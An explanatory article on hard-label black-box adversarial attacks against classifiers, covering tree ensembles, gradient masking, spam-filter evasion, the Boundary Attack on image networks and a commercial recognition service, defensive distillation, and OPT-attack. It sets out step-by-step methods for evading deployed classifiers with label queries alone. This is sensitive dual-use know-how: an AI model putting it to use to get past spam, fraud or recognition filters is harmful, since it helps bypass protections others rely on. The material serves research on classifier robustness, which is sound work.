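# Hard-label black-box adversarial attacks and their use against tree models and other non-smooth classifiers

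## Minimal distortion, levels of access and tree classifiers

A hard-label black-box adversarial attack finds a small change to an input that alters a classifier's answer, using only the labels the classifier returns. The attacker repeatedly submits slightly different inputs and reads the label returned for each. Each exchange is called a query. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on large image-recognition networks, and its term "decision-based" is still used alongside "hard-label".

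A hard-label attack does not need the model's gradient, the vector of rates at which the output changes with each input feature. It therefore works on models that have no useful gradient, mainly decision trees and their ensembles. These models are common outside image recognition. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes tree ensembles as strong, widely adopted methods for tabular data in healthcare and finance.

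Adversarial examples are older than hard-label attacks on neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004 and effective gradient-based methods against neural networks to 2013.

### Distance to a different label

A classifier f assigns a label to every possible input. An input with d numerical features (the pixels of an image, or the columns of a table) is a point in d-dimensional space, so the classifier divides that space into labelled regions. The decision boundary is the surface separating regions with different labels. An adversarial example for an input x₀ is a point close to x₀ that f labels differently from x₀. The true label doesn't matter, so a small enough change that really turned a handwritten 3 into an 8 would also count.

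Saying that two inputs are "close" requires a measure of distance, or norm. If an attacker raises one feature by 3 and another by 4, the ℓ1 norm adds the absolute changes and gives 7. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) notes that minimising ℓ1 favours changes to a few features, while minimising ℓ∞ spreads a change as evenly as possible; ℓ2 falls between them. The features of an image all share one scale, but a table may have one column of ages and another of incomes, and *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) warns that a single tolerance for all features can then mislead. A distance reported for tabular data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the features were scaled.

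An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than the original. A targeted attack has to produce one label chosen in advance, which is at least as hard and usually requires a larger change to the input. With only two labels, the two goals are the same.

The minimal distortion r* is the smallest distance from x₀ to any point with a different label:

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x₀ + δ) ≠ f(x₀)

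An adversarial example found at distance D proves that r* is at most D, so D is an upper bound on r*. A certified lower bound is a radius L within which a proof excludes every adversarial example, so r* is at least L. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish attacks, which give upper bounds, from verifiers, which give lower bounds. Labels alone cannot certify a lower bound, because a finite list of them leaves room for a different label between the points tried. The section on nine boosted-tree benchmarks gives the proof.

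### What the attacker can see

| Attack | What the attacker has | How the attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's structure and parameters | Computes a gradient where one exists, or exploits the structure directly |
| Score-based | Class probabilities or other scores for each query | Estimates slopes from differences between scores, or keeps random changes that improve the score |
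| Transfer | Training data or a stand-in for it, and a substitute model | Attacks the substitute, then tries the result on the real target |
| Hard-label | The predicted label for each query | Searches for places where the label changes |

White-box access to a model does not guarantee access to gradients, although many papers treat the two as the same. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that an attacker who can read every threshold in a tree ensemble still has no gradient to follow.

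Papers classify transfer attacks differently. Brendel and colleagues put them in their own category because these attacks rely on information about the training data. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) counts them as decision-based attacks, and one version does train its substitute model on labels obtained from the target. It seems better to treat them separately from decision-based attacks here, since a transfer attack may fail because the substitute is poor rather than because the target is robust. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that attacks through a substitute usually produce much larger distortions and succeed less often.

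A hard-label attacker must start with at least one input, however far from x₀, that already has a suitable label. After that, the main constraint is the number of queries. According to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, and a provider could also treat a burst of near-identical inputs as a sign of fraud.

The loss of scores matters more than it may appear to. A score-based attacker can estimate a gradient from outside the model by finite differences: change feature j by a small amount h, query again, and divide the change in the score s by h,

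[s(x + h·eⱼ) − s(x)] / h

where eⱼ is a unit step along feature j. If a network's score for the original class falls from 0.900 to 0.899 when h is 0.01, the estimated slope is −0.1, and the attacker learns that raising this feature helps.

The same calculation fails when the attacker sees only labels. Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard attack loss, which is essentially the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes. A label is equivalent to a score of 1 for the winning class and 0 for the rest, so the loss is 1 wherever the label stays the same and −1 wherever it changes. Two neighbouring queries almost always return the same label, which makes the estimated slope exactly zero. In the rare case where the step crosses the boundary, the estimate is −2/h, whose size depends on the attacker's choice of h and not on how steep the underlying score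 is. Hard-label attacks avoid this problem by measuring locations instead of slopes. One example is the boundary distance g(θ), the distance from x₀ in direction θ at which the label first changes.

### Two trees added together

A decision tree is a nested set of threshold tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number and sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds an output value. One tree is usually too weak for practical use, so practitioners combine many.

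Random forests are trained with some randomness so that their trees make different errors. In the original method the trees vote, but the Python library scikit-learn averages their probabilities. Gradient-boosted ensembles are trained one tree at a time, with each tree chosen to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of the leaf values that the input reaches. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes a widely used implementation. Of 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle during 2015, 17 used it. The two families look much alike to an attacker, and XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* treats them as the same kind of model, trained in different ways.

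A tiny ensemble with two features, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show how the sum behaves.

- Tree A gives −2 if x₁ ≤ 5. If x₁ > 5, it gives +1 when x₂ ≤ 9 and −2 when x₂ > 9.
- Tree B gives −2 if x₂ ≤ 6, and +1 if x₂ > 6.

The ensemble adds the two values and returns the label "plus" if the sum is above zero and "minus" otherwise.

| Region | Tree A | Tree B | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 5, x₂ ≤ 6 | −2 | −2 | −4 | minus |
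| x₁ ≤ 5, x₂ > 6 | −2 | +1 | −1 | minus |
| x₁ > 5, x₂ ≤ 6 | +1 | −2 | −1 | minus |
| x₁ > 5, 6 < x₂ ≤ 9 | +1 | +1 | +2 | plus |
| x₁ > 5, x₂ > 9 | −2 | +1 | −1 | minus |

Each leaf corresponds to a box containing the inputs that reach it. The root's box is the whole space, and each test on the path to a leaf restricts the box on one side. Chen, Zhang and colleagues write the result as a product of intervals, (l₁, r₁] × … × (l_d, r_d], in which every limit is either infinite or a threshold on that path. The leaf of tree A with value +1 has the box (5, ∞) × (−∞, 9]. An input reaches a given pair of leaves only if it lies in both boxes, and any overlap between boxes is also a box. In this example, the boxes of the two +1 leaves overlap in (5, ∞) × (6, 9], the only region labelled plus.

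One tree has three leaves and the other has two, which makes six pairs of leaves. The table has only five rows because no input can have x₂ both above 9 and at most 6. With K trees of N leaves each, the number of combinations can approach N^K. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding r* for a general tree ensemble involves an NP-complete problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

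In the toy example, r* is easy to compute. Suppose x₀ is (2, 2), where the score is −4. Every plus point has x₁ above 5 and x₂ above 6, so the attacker has to raise x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 4 (strictly, by slightly more, since the values 5 and 6 themselves fail the tests). That makes r* equal to 7 in ℓ1, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞. An attack that stopped at (7, 8) would have found a valid adversarial example at ℓ2 distance 7.81, but this would show only that r* is at most 7.81 in ℓ2.

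### Why the gradient carries no information

The score is constant inside each box, so its slope there is zero. On a face where the score jumps, the slope does not exist. Converting the score to a probability leaves these flat regions and jumps in place. XGBoost passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1 (*ZKBoost*, 2026), which turns the toy scores −4, −1 and +2 into about 0.02, 0.27 and 0.88. A score-based attacker would see only these three values, however many points it queried. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the same problem in XGBoost models, where finite differences of the score are near zero within a leaf. Their random forests were less affected.

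A zero gradient does not protect a classifier from adversarial examples. The gradient is zero at (4.99, 7), where raising x₁ by little more than 0.01 changes the label, and it is also zero at (2, 2), whose nearest plus point is 5 away. This is called gradient masking. The attacker can't use the gradient to find nearby adversarial examples, but they still exist. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) mentions the belief that zero gradients might make trees more robust than neural networks. However, in a 2016 comparison on handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found tree ensembles the most brittle of the models they tested, despite competitive accuracy.

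*Soft Learning* (2026) proves what it calls partial adversarial immunity for ensembles in which piecewise-constant models, such as trees, hold more than half of the weight. These models give a gradient-based attack no signal, and their outputs stay the same as long as the changed input remains in the same cell. The paper limits the result to white-box gradient attacks. Even for those attacks, the result depends mostly on the input staying in its cell, since no attack of any kind can change a constant output without leaving the cell. The theorem sets no minimum cell size.

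### Steps in the score and corners in the boundary

People who call a tree model "non-smooth" may mean either of two things, and the difference matters for what an attack can do.

One problem is that the output changes in steps. This is true of every hard-label oracle (any system that answers queries with labels alone), whatever model lies behind it. For example, a ReLU network is a common type of neural network whose units replace negative values with zero. In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) start from the well-known fact that such a network's score is continuous and made of linear pieces, so it has a usable slope almost everywhere. But if the interface reports only the winning label, the attacker still faces a step function. Access to the scores would solve this problem for the network but not for the trees, whose scores also change in steps.

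The other is a decision boundary with corners. In the toy example, the boundary follows the lines x₁ = 5, x₂ = 6 and x₂ = 9, and turns through a right angle where they meet. Every face of a tree ensemble's boundary is perpendicular to one of the feature axes, so the boundary can only turn at right angles. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes network boundaries that also have corners. They are locally flat and bend where they cross a boundary from an earlier layer, though these bends can be slight.

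The corner at (5, 6) is also the point of the plus region nearest to x₀. Only a quarter of a small circle around this corner lies in the plus region, compared with half for a point on a flat stretch of boundary. If k features had to cross their thresholds together, the share would be 1 in 2^k. Random probing near such a point therefore mostly returns the original label. The boundary also has no single perpendicular direction there, which is a problem for attacks that try to estimate one.

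Chen, Jordan and Wainwright define the boundary as the set of inputs where the best score on each side is tied. They prove that their hard-label attack converges, assuming that the gap between the scores varies smoothly and has a non-zero gradient along the boundary. The toy ensemble's score jumps from −1 to +2 without passing through zero, so it has no boundary under their definition. The attack still runs on trees because it needs only labels, but the convergence proof does not apply.

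Steps in a classifier's output are a smaller obstacle to these attacks than corners in its decision boundary. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* observes that the distance to the boundary usually varies smoothly within a local region even when the prediction does not, and OPT-attack relies on this. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, show how an attack that follows the boundary of a tree ensemble can get stuck at a point where every small move along it leads away from x₀, although a closer adversarial example lies just beyond the next corner.

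## The Boundary Attack on image networks and a commercial recognition service

Research on evading a classifier through label queries began with spam filters. A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones the filter blocks. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many tests a spammer needs to find the smallest change that gets a given message past the filter. They measured the change with a weighted ℓ1 norm, which gives each feature its own weight, and their "minimal adversarial cost" is r* in that norm.

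### Guarantees for linear and convex classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one flagged message and one that passes. The attacker changes the features of the flagged message one at a time to match the other message until the label flips, which shows that the last feature changed has a non-zero weight. A binary search along that feature finds a point almost on the boundary. The attacker then moves the feature back one unit and measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the label again. A feature that has to move 2 units has half the weight of the one used in the search. Knowing the relative weights, the attacker changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the penalty for changing it.

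For numerical features, Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets within a factor 1 + ε of the minimal cost, for any ε above zero, with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features. Yes-or-no features are harder, because deciding whether a given feature can affect the label is NP-complete. If every change costs the same, though, a simple search gets within a factor of two. It starts from a message that passes and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes.

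Lowd and Meek tested the second method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove 23,000 dictionary words. The median run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other, and needed less than 17% more changes to the message than the minimum. The worst run needed 50% more. They could compute the minimum because they had the filters' weights, which a real spammer would not have. Between 16% and 28% of runs, depending on the filter, failed at the start because the attacker never found a single word that changed the label.

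The same paper gives an example of why no such guarantee holds for classifiers in general. Suppose a spam filter with n yes-or-no features passes only two messages, and the attacker knows one of them. The other may be much closer to the message the attacker wants to send, but the filter blocks everything else, so the attacker can only guess among 2ⁿ possibilities. A decision tree can represent this filter by giving each of the two messages its own leaf.

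*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the guarantees to classifiers in which one of the two classes forms a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, and so do anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere.

The toy ensemble from the previous section also qualifies, since its plus region, x₁ > 5 and 6 < x₂ ≤ 9, is convex. The point x₀ = (8, 7) lies inside that region. The points within ℓ1 distance 0.9 of x₀ form a diamond with corners at (8.9, 7), (7.1, 7), (8, 7.9) and (8, 6.1), and the ensemble returns "plus" at all four. An attacker who knows that the plus region is convex can conclude that the whole diamond is plus, so r* is at least 0.9. At distance 1.1, the ensemble returns "minus" at the corner (8, 5.9), so r* is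 at most 1.1.

In D dimensions the diamond has 2D corners, and a binary search on its size narrows the gap between the two bounds. For a 784-pixel handwritten digit with starting bounds a factor of 1,000 apart, the search gets within 10% of r* in seven rounds and fewer than 11,000 queries.

This lower bound depends on convexity as well as on the labels. If the toy ensemble had a third tree, with value −5 in the small box (8.1, 8.3] × (7.1, 7.3] and 0 everywhere else, every query above would return the same label, but r* would be only slightly more than 0.2. An attacker who doesn't know the shape of the regions can't rule out such a box.

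Even with convexity, the result depends on the norm. If x₀ lies in the convex class and the attacker measures distance in ℓ2, Nelson and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries to get within a factor 1 + ε of r*. For 784 pixels and a factor of two, this is (4/3)³⁹¹, or about 7 × 10⁴⁸. If the convex class is the one the attacker wants to reach, a randomised search works for ℓ2 as well, but its cost grows roughly as D⁵, which is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for the same image. Since convex classes are a special case, the first bound also rules out any practical attack that is guaranteed to come within a factor of two of r* in ℓ2 on every classifier. A general hard-label attack has to do without that guarantee.

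### A random walk that stays adversarial

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018, gives up the guarantee and makes almost no assumptions about the classifier. It starts at an image that already has a suitable label, often very far from the original image, and moves closer to the original, whereas most earlier attacks on neural networks started at the original and moved away until the label changed.

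For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 255. If the classifier happens to give the noise the original label, the attacker draws again. For a targeted attack, the starting image is any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class. If D is the current distance from the original x₀, each round then goes as follows:

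1. Draw a random direction, with an independent Gaussian value for each pixel, and scale it to length δD.
2. Add it to the current image and project the result back onto the sphere of radius D around x₀. The image has now moved sideways, without getting closer or further away.
3. Query this image. If it has lost its adversarial label, discard it and draw a new direction.
4. Otherwise move a distance εD straight towards x₀ and query again. Accept the new image only if its label is still adversarial.

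Every accepted image is a valid adversarial example, and none is further from the original than the one before. The attacker can therefore stop at any time, and the current D is an upper bound on r*. With ε at 0.01, each accepted step removes 1% of the remaining distance, so 69 accepted steps halve it. In practice many steps fail, and ε has to shrink as the walk goes on.

The sideways step is necessary because an image that moves straight towards x₀ soon reaches the boundary and can go no further. Moving sideways can take it to a place where the inward step can again bring it closer to x₀ before it reaches the boundary.

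### Two step sizes and the 50% rule

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. The rule for the sideways size δ assumes that a smooth boundary looks flat from close up. If the current image lies on a flat boundary, every direction that leads to the adversarial side has an opposite that leads to the other side, so about half of all small sideways steps should keep the adversarial label. A success rate well below 50% suggests that the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attack reduces δ. If the rate is close to 50% or higher, the attack increases δ to make faster progress. At a corner of a tree ensemble's boundary, the rate stays below half however short the steps are, as the section on Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack explains.

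The inward step size ε is adjusted in a similar way, shrinking when too many inward moves fail and growing when most succeed. Brendel and colleagues found that the boundary typically gets flatter as the walk approaches the original image, and that ε has to get smaller for the walk to make progress. The group released the attack in the Foolbox software library, whose documentation page *Decision-based attacks* lists a starting value of 0.01 for both step sizes and an adaptation factor of 1.5. It also lists a default of 5,000 iterations, so a run with default settings may stop well before it converges.

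Convergence here means that ε has shrunk to almost zero. To see why this happens, suppose the boundary is flat and the current image is at the point on it closest to x₀. The sphere around x₀ that passes through this point touches the boundary only there, and the rest of the sphere lies on the original's side. Every sideways or inward step, however small, therefore restores the original label, and the attack rejects it.

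The same thing happens at any local minimum, a boundary point closer to x₀ than the boundary points around it but not necessarily the closest of all. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on a single image and found that the runs ended in two different minima at similar distances. The similar distances suggest that the attack is stable, but they still give only an upper bound on the smallest distance, since all ten runs could have missed a closer region. Cheng and colleagues also criticised the random walk for having no convergence guarantee.

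### Distances on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three white-box methods in 2017. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network with a linear classifier and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to jointly minimise the distance from the original image and a penalty for keeping the original label.

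The test used 1,000 images each from MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 250 from ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Each image's score is the squared ℓ2 length of the change divided by N, the number of input values. The table gives the median score over all images, and a lower score means the adversarial example is closer to the original image.

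| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3, ImageNet (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack ranked first on CIFAR-10 and second on the other four networks. In a later summary, Brendel and colleagues wrote that its median perturbation was always within a factor of two of the best attack's. The scores are squared distances, so the differences in actual distance are smaller than they look. The largest relative gap was on MNIST, where the Boundary Attack's median distance was about 28% larger than that of the best attack, Carlini-Wagner.

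The Boundary Attack uses only labels, yet on four of the five networks it found closer adversarial examples than Carlini-Wagner, which has full access to the network. This can happen because a white-box attack is also a search, and it can stop too early or in the wrong place. Carlini-Wagner's typical distance on those four networks must have been above r*, since the Boundary Attack found closer examples. DeepFool found closer examples than the Boundary Attack on all three ImageNet networks.

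Targeted attacks produced larger distances than untargeted ones. On VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's score rose from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, a nearly sixfold increase in distance. Carlini-Wagner did better, with a score of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. It also did better in the targeted tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, by smaller margins.

The Boundary Attack needed many queries because it used only labels. Brendel and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. A forward pass computes an output, as a query does, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

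| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini-Wagner | about 16,000 | about 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | about 1,200,000 | 0 |

Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so attacking one image with 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much sooner. In one targeted run, the starting picture showed a Dalmatian and the original image showed a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image looked to people like an ordinary cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

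### Was Carlini-Wagner run properly?

Carlini-Wagner minimises a sum of the form

distance + c × penalty

where the constant c sets how much a change of label matters relative to a small distance. If c is too small, the attack never changes the label. If it is too large, the attack changes the label but goes further than it needs to. The best value differs from image to image. Cheng and colleagues objected in 2018 that the 2017 comparison had used a single value of c, and they repeated it on 100 images per dataset with a binary search for c on each image.

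Carlini-Wagner now had a smaller average ℓ2 distance than the longest Boundary Attack runs on all three datasets. The distances were 0.99 and 1.11 on MNIST, 0.10 and 0.15 on CIFAR-10, and 1.94 and 3.77 on ImageNet. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the ImageNet gap is partly due to their stopping the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries on average. Brendel and colleagues had let it use more than four times as many.

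The explanation about c is doubtful, however. Brendel and colleagues wrote that they ran the original Carlini-Wagner code with its default settings. In a modified copy of that code, the defaults in Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016) include a nine-step binary search for c on every image. They also allow at most 10,000 optimisation steps for each value of c, so trying only one value would not account for the 16,000 passes that Brendel and colleagues counted.

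Converted to ℓ2 distance, the 2017 medians on CIFAR-10 are about 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.13 for the Boundary Attack. Carlini-Wagner improved by about a third in the rerun, while the Boundary Attack got slightly worse. The comparison is rough because it assumes the same pixel scale and sets medians against averages from separately trained networks. It still suggests that the 2017 Carlini-Wagner run could have found smaller perturbations, whether or not c was the reason.

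### Defensive distillation

The strongest argument for label-only attacks in the 2017 paper comes from a defence that had already failed. Defensive distillation trains a network in a way that makes its gradients almost vanish. A network normally converts its raw class scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, here with an additional parameter T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

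The defender trains a first network at a high temperature T, then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender sets T back to 1 when the second network is put into use. Suppose two classes have raw scores 40 apart. At T = 20 the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. At T = 1 the smaller one is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the larger one rounds to exactly 1 in the arithmetic that most networks use. Small changes to the image no longer measurably change the probabilities, so a gradient computed from them is useless.

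In early tests, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then computed gradients from the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and the success rate returned to almost 100%.

That repair required access to the raw scores. The Boundary Attack doesn't need the repair because it uses only the winning label, and dividing all the scores by the same T never changes which one is largest. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. FGSM failed on both networks. The Boundary Attack's median score rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ on the ordinary MNIST network to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on the distilled one, an increase of about 8% in distance. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

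Brendel and colleagues call these distances fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This fits the results well on MNIST but less well on CIFAR-10, where the median distance rose by about 52%. Distillation may have moved the boundary a little further away, or the attack may have found a worse minimum. Both distances are upper bounds, so comparing them cannot establish which explanation is right. The test does show, however, that the original success rate of 0.5% was an artefact of gradient masking, because adversarial examples exist close to the images on both distilled networks. The section on RayS covers other defences that fail in this way.

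### Brand logos and celebrity faces

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models that they could reach only over the internet. Both came from Clarifai, which sells image recognition as an online service. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The service returned confidence scores with the names it identified, but the attack used only the top name. The attack succeeded if Clarifai reported a different name or none at all.

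The researchers chose several pictures with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to a square, resized them to 100 × 100 pixels and confirmed that Clarifai identified each one correctly. The attack worked without any knowledge of the models' design or training data. For a few pictures, including the Shell and SAP logos, the squared distance per pixel was around 10⁻⁷, as on the ImageNet networks. For most of the others it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the unsquared distance was at least 100 times as large. Some of the altered images had slightly visible noise, though most remained very hard to tell from the originals.

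Brendel and colleagues describe the Clarifai models as harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19. This fits their results, but it doesn't establish that the models were more robust. The distance could also have been larger because the walk stopped early or settled in a poor local minimum, and nobody could check this with a white-box attack without access to the models. The pictures were a small, hand-picked set, so the experiment doesn't provide a success rate for the service as a whole.

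## OPT-attack on gradient-boosted trees

OPT-attack, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in July 2018, uses labels to measure how far the decision boundary is from x₀ in a given direction, whereas the Boundary Attack uses each label only to accept or reject a step. OPT-attack repeats the measurement in slightly different directions and turns towards those where the boundary is closer.

### Distance as a function of direction

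A direction θ is any non-zero vector with d entries. For an untargeted attack, the boundary distance is

g(θ) = min λ > 0 subject to f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x₀)

For a targeted attack, the condition is that f returns the target label. Because θ is divided by its length, g depends only on the direction of θ. The closest adversarial example must lie in some direction from x₀, so the smallest value of g over all directions is r*. The value of g in any other direction is an upper bound on r*.

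The definition of g needs a small change for trees. If the label changes wherever x₁ > 6, a ray towards that region has no first adversarial point, because the point at x₁ = 6 still has the old label. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) therefore defines g as an infimum, the greatest lower bound of the adversarial distances along the ray, and sets g to +∞ if the ray never meets an adversarial region.

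### Measuring the distance with labels

Suppose x₀ is (0, 0) and the label changes only where x₁ > 6. A ray that goes right from x₀ with slope s reaches the boundary at distance 6√(1 + s²), which is about 6.12 when s = 0.2. The attacker doesn't know this formula and has to find the distance by querying.

The first measurement starts with a coarse search, which queries points at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on until the label changes. If α is 0.5 and the label first changes at distance 6.5, the search takes 13 queries and places the boundary between 6.0 and 6.5. A binary search then repeatedly queries the midpoint of the interval and keeps the half that contains the change. Another 13 queries narrow the interval to less than 0.0001.

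Later measurements take fewer queries because the direction changes only slightly each time. The attack starts from the previous distance v and queries the point at that distance in the new direction. If the label is still the original, it raises the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes; otherwise, it lowers the distance by 1% at a time until the original label returns. A binary search then locates the boundary more precisely. If the slope moves from 0.2 to 0.205, two queries bracket the new boundary and ten more locate it to within 0.0001.

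The procedure always returns the outer end of the final interval, where a query has produced a different label. Every distance OPT-attack reports therefore corresponds to a real adversarial example, though not necessarily the first one along the ray.

### Estimating a gradient and choosing a step

To decide where to turn, the attack draws a vector u with an independent Gaussian value for each feature and computes

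ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u

with β = 0.005. This is the finite-difference method that fails on labels, but here it measures changes in distance. In the half-plane example, the direction of unit length with slope 0.2 is about (0.981, 0.196). If u happens to be (0, 1), the distance rises from 6.1188 to 6.1249, and the estimate is (0, 1.21). The attack subtracts a multiple of this from θ. A step size of 0.1 reduces the slope to 0.076 and the distance to 6.02.

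An estimate from one random vector u only measures how g changes along u. With hundreds of features, such an estimate is very noisy, so Cheng and colleagues average the estimates from 20 vectors. On an MNIST network, using one vector per step gave an average final ℓ2 distance of 2.05 after 9,820 queries. Five vectors gave 1.06 after 59,901 queries, and 20 gave 1.01 after 126,486. Increasing the number to 25 changed the distance very little.

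This works only if the distances are measured precisely. If each distance can be off by 0.001, the difference between two can be off by 0.002, and dividing by 0.005 gives an error of up to 0.4 in a slope of about 1.2. A tolerance of 0.0001 reduces the maximum error to 0.04, but each measurement then takes 12 queries, so a step with 20 vectors takes 240. Sign-OPT, a later attack covered in the next section, needs only one query per vector because it tests only whether the distance rises or falls.

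OPT-attack chooses the step size with a backtracking line search. It tries a step, measures g at the new direction, and shortens the step if the distance has not fallen. The search uses extra queries, but Cheng and colleagues found it more stable than a fixed step size, and nobody has to tune the step size by hand.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The theorem in the 2018 paper assumes that g has a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, meaning that the gradients at any two directions differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. This rules out jumps and sharp bends in g. The theorem also assumes that the smallest value of g is finite, that β is at most about δ/(dL), and that each distance measurement has an error of order βδ² or less. Under these conditions, O(d/δ²) iterations are enough to make the average squared length of the gradient over the run at most δ².

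The number of iterations thus grows in proportion to the number of features, and halving δ quadruples it. Each iteration needs several distance measurements, but the binary search adds only a logarithmic factor to the query count.

A small gradient means the search is near a stationary point, where small turns in any direction hardly change the distance. That point may be a local minimum with a distance far above r*. Cheng and colleagues describe the theorem as the first to guarantee a convergence rate for a hard-label attack. Nelson and colleagues' earlier guarantee for convex classes was stronger, because it bounded the gap to r*.

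Cheng and colleagues give a weaker bound of O(d²/δ³) for a g that is only Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in direction changes the distance by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Such a g can have corners but not jumps.

Later theory has kept similar assumptions. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes ARS-OPT, which minimises the same boundary distance but adds momentum, so that each step also draws on earlier ones. The paper proves that, for an idealised version, the gap to the optimum shrinks as 1/T² over T iterations if the distance is a smooth and convex function of θ. But the distance isn't convex even in the half-plane example. A convex function's value at the midpoint between two inputs is at most the average of its values at those inputs. The distance is 6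 for θ = (1, 0) and 8.49 for θ = (3, 3), but at the midpoint (2, 1.5) it is 7.5, which is above their average of 7.24.

The attack can still work when its theorem doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues tested it on image networks but not on trees. After 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack on a Swin Transformer, the average distance was 7.21, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT. On Inception-v4 it did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, at 9.30 against 8.79.

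### Results on image networks

When Cheng and colleagues reran the Boundary Attack (see the previous section), they also ran OPT-attack. The table gives average ℓ2 distances in untargeted attacks, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset | Boundary Attack, longest run | OPT-attack, medium run | OPT-attack, longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.109 (143,357) | 1.049 (51,683) | 1.011 (126,486) |
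| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 (220,144) | 0.163 (77,327) | 0.145 (133,662) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.77 (260,797) | 4.71 (127,086) | 3.11 (237,342) |

In its longest runs, OPT-attack found closer adversarial examples than the Boundary Attack with fewer queries on all three datasets, except in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. In that case, OPT-attack reached a distance of 0.230 and the Boundary Attack reached 0.212, but the Boundary Attack used about 70% more queries. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack did better than both.

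The paper's published version (2019) adds a baseline that tries random directions. On MNIST, 300,000 random directions produced an adversarial example within distance 1.0 for only 2% of images. On ImageNet, 480,000 directions produced none within distance 3.11. The gradient steps therefore matter a great deal in these high-dimensional spaces.

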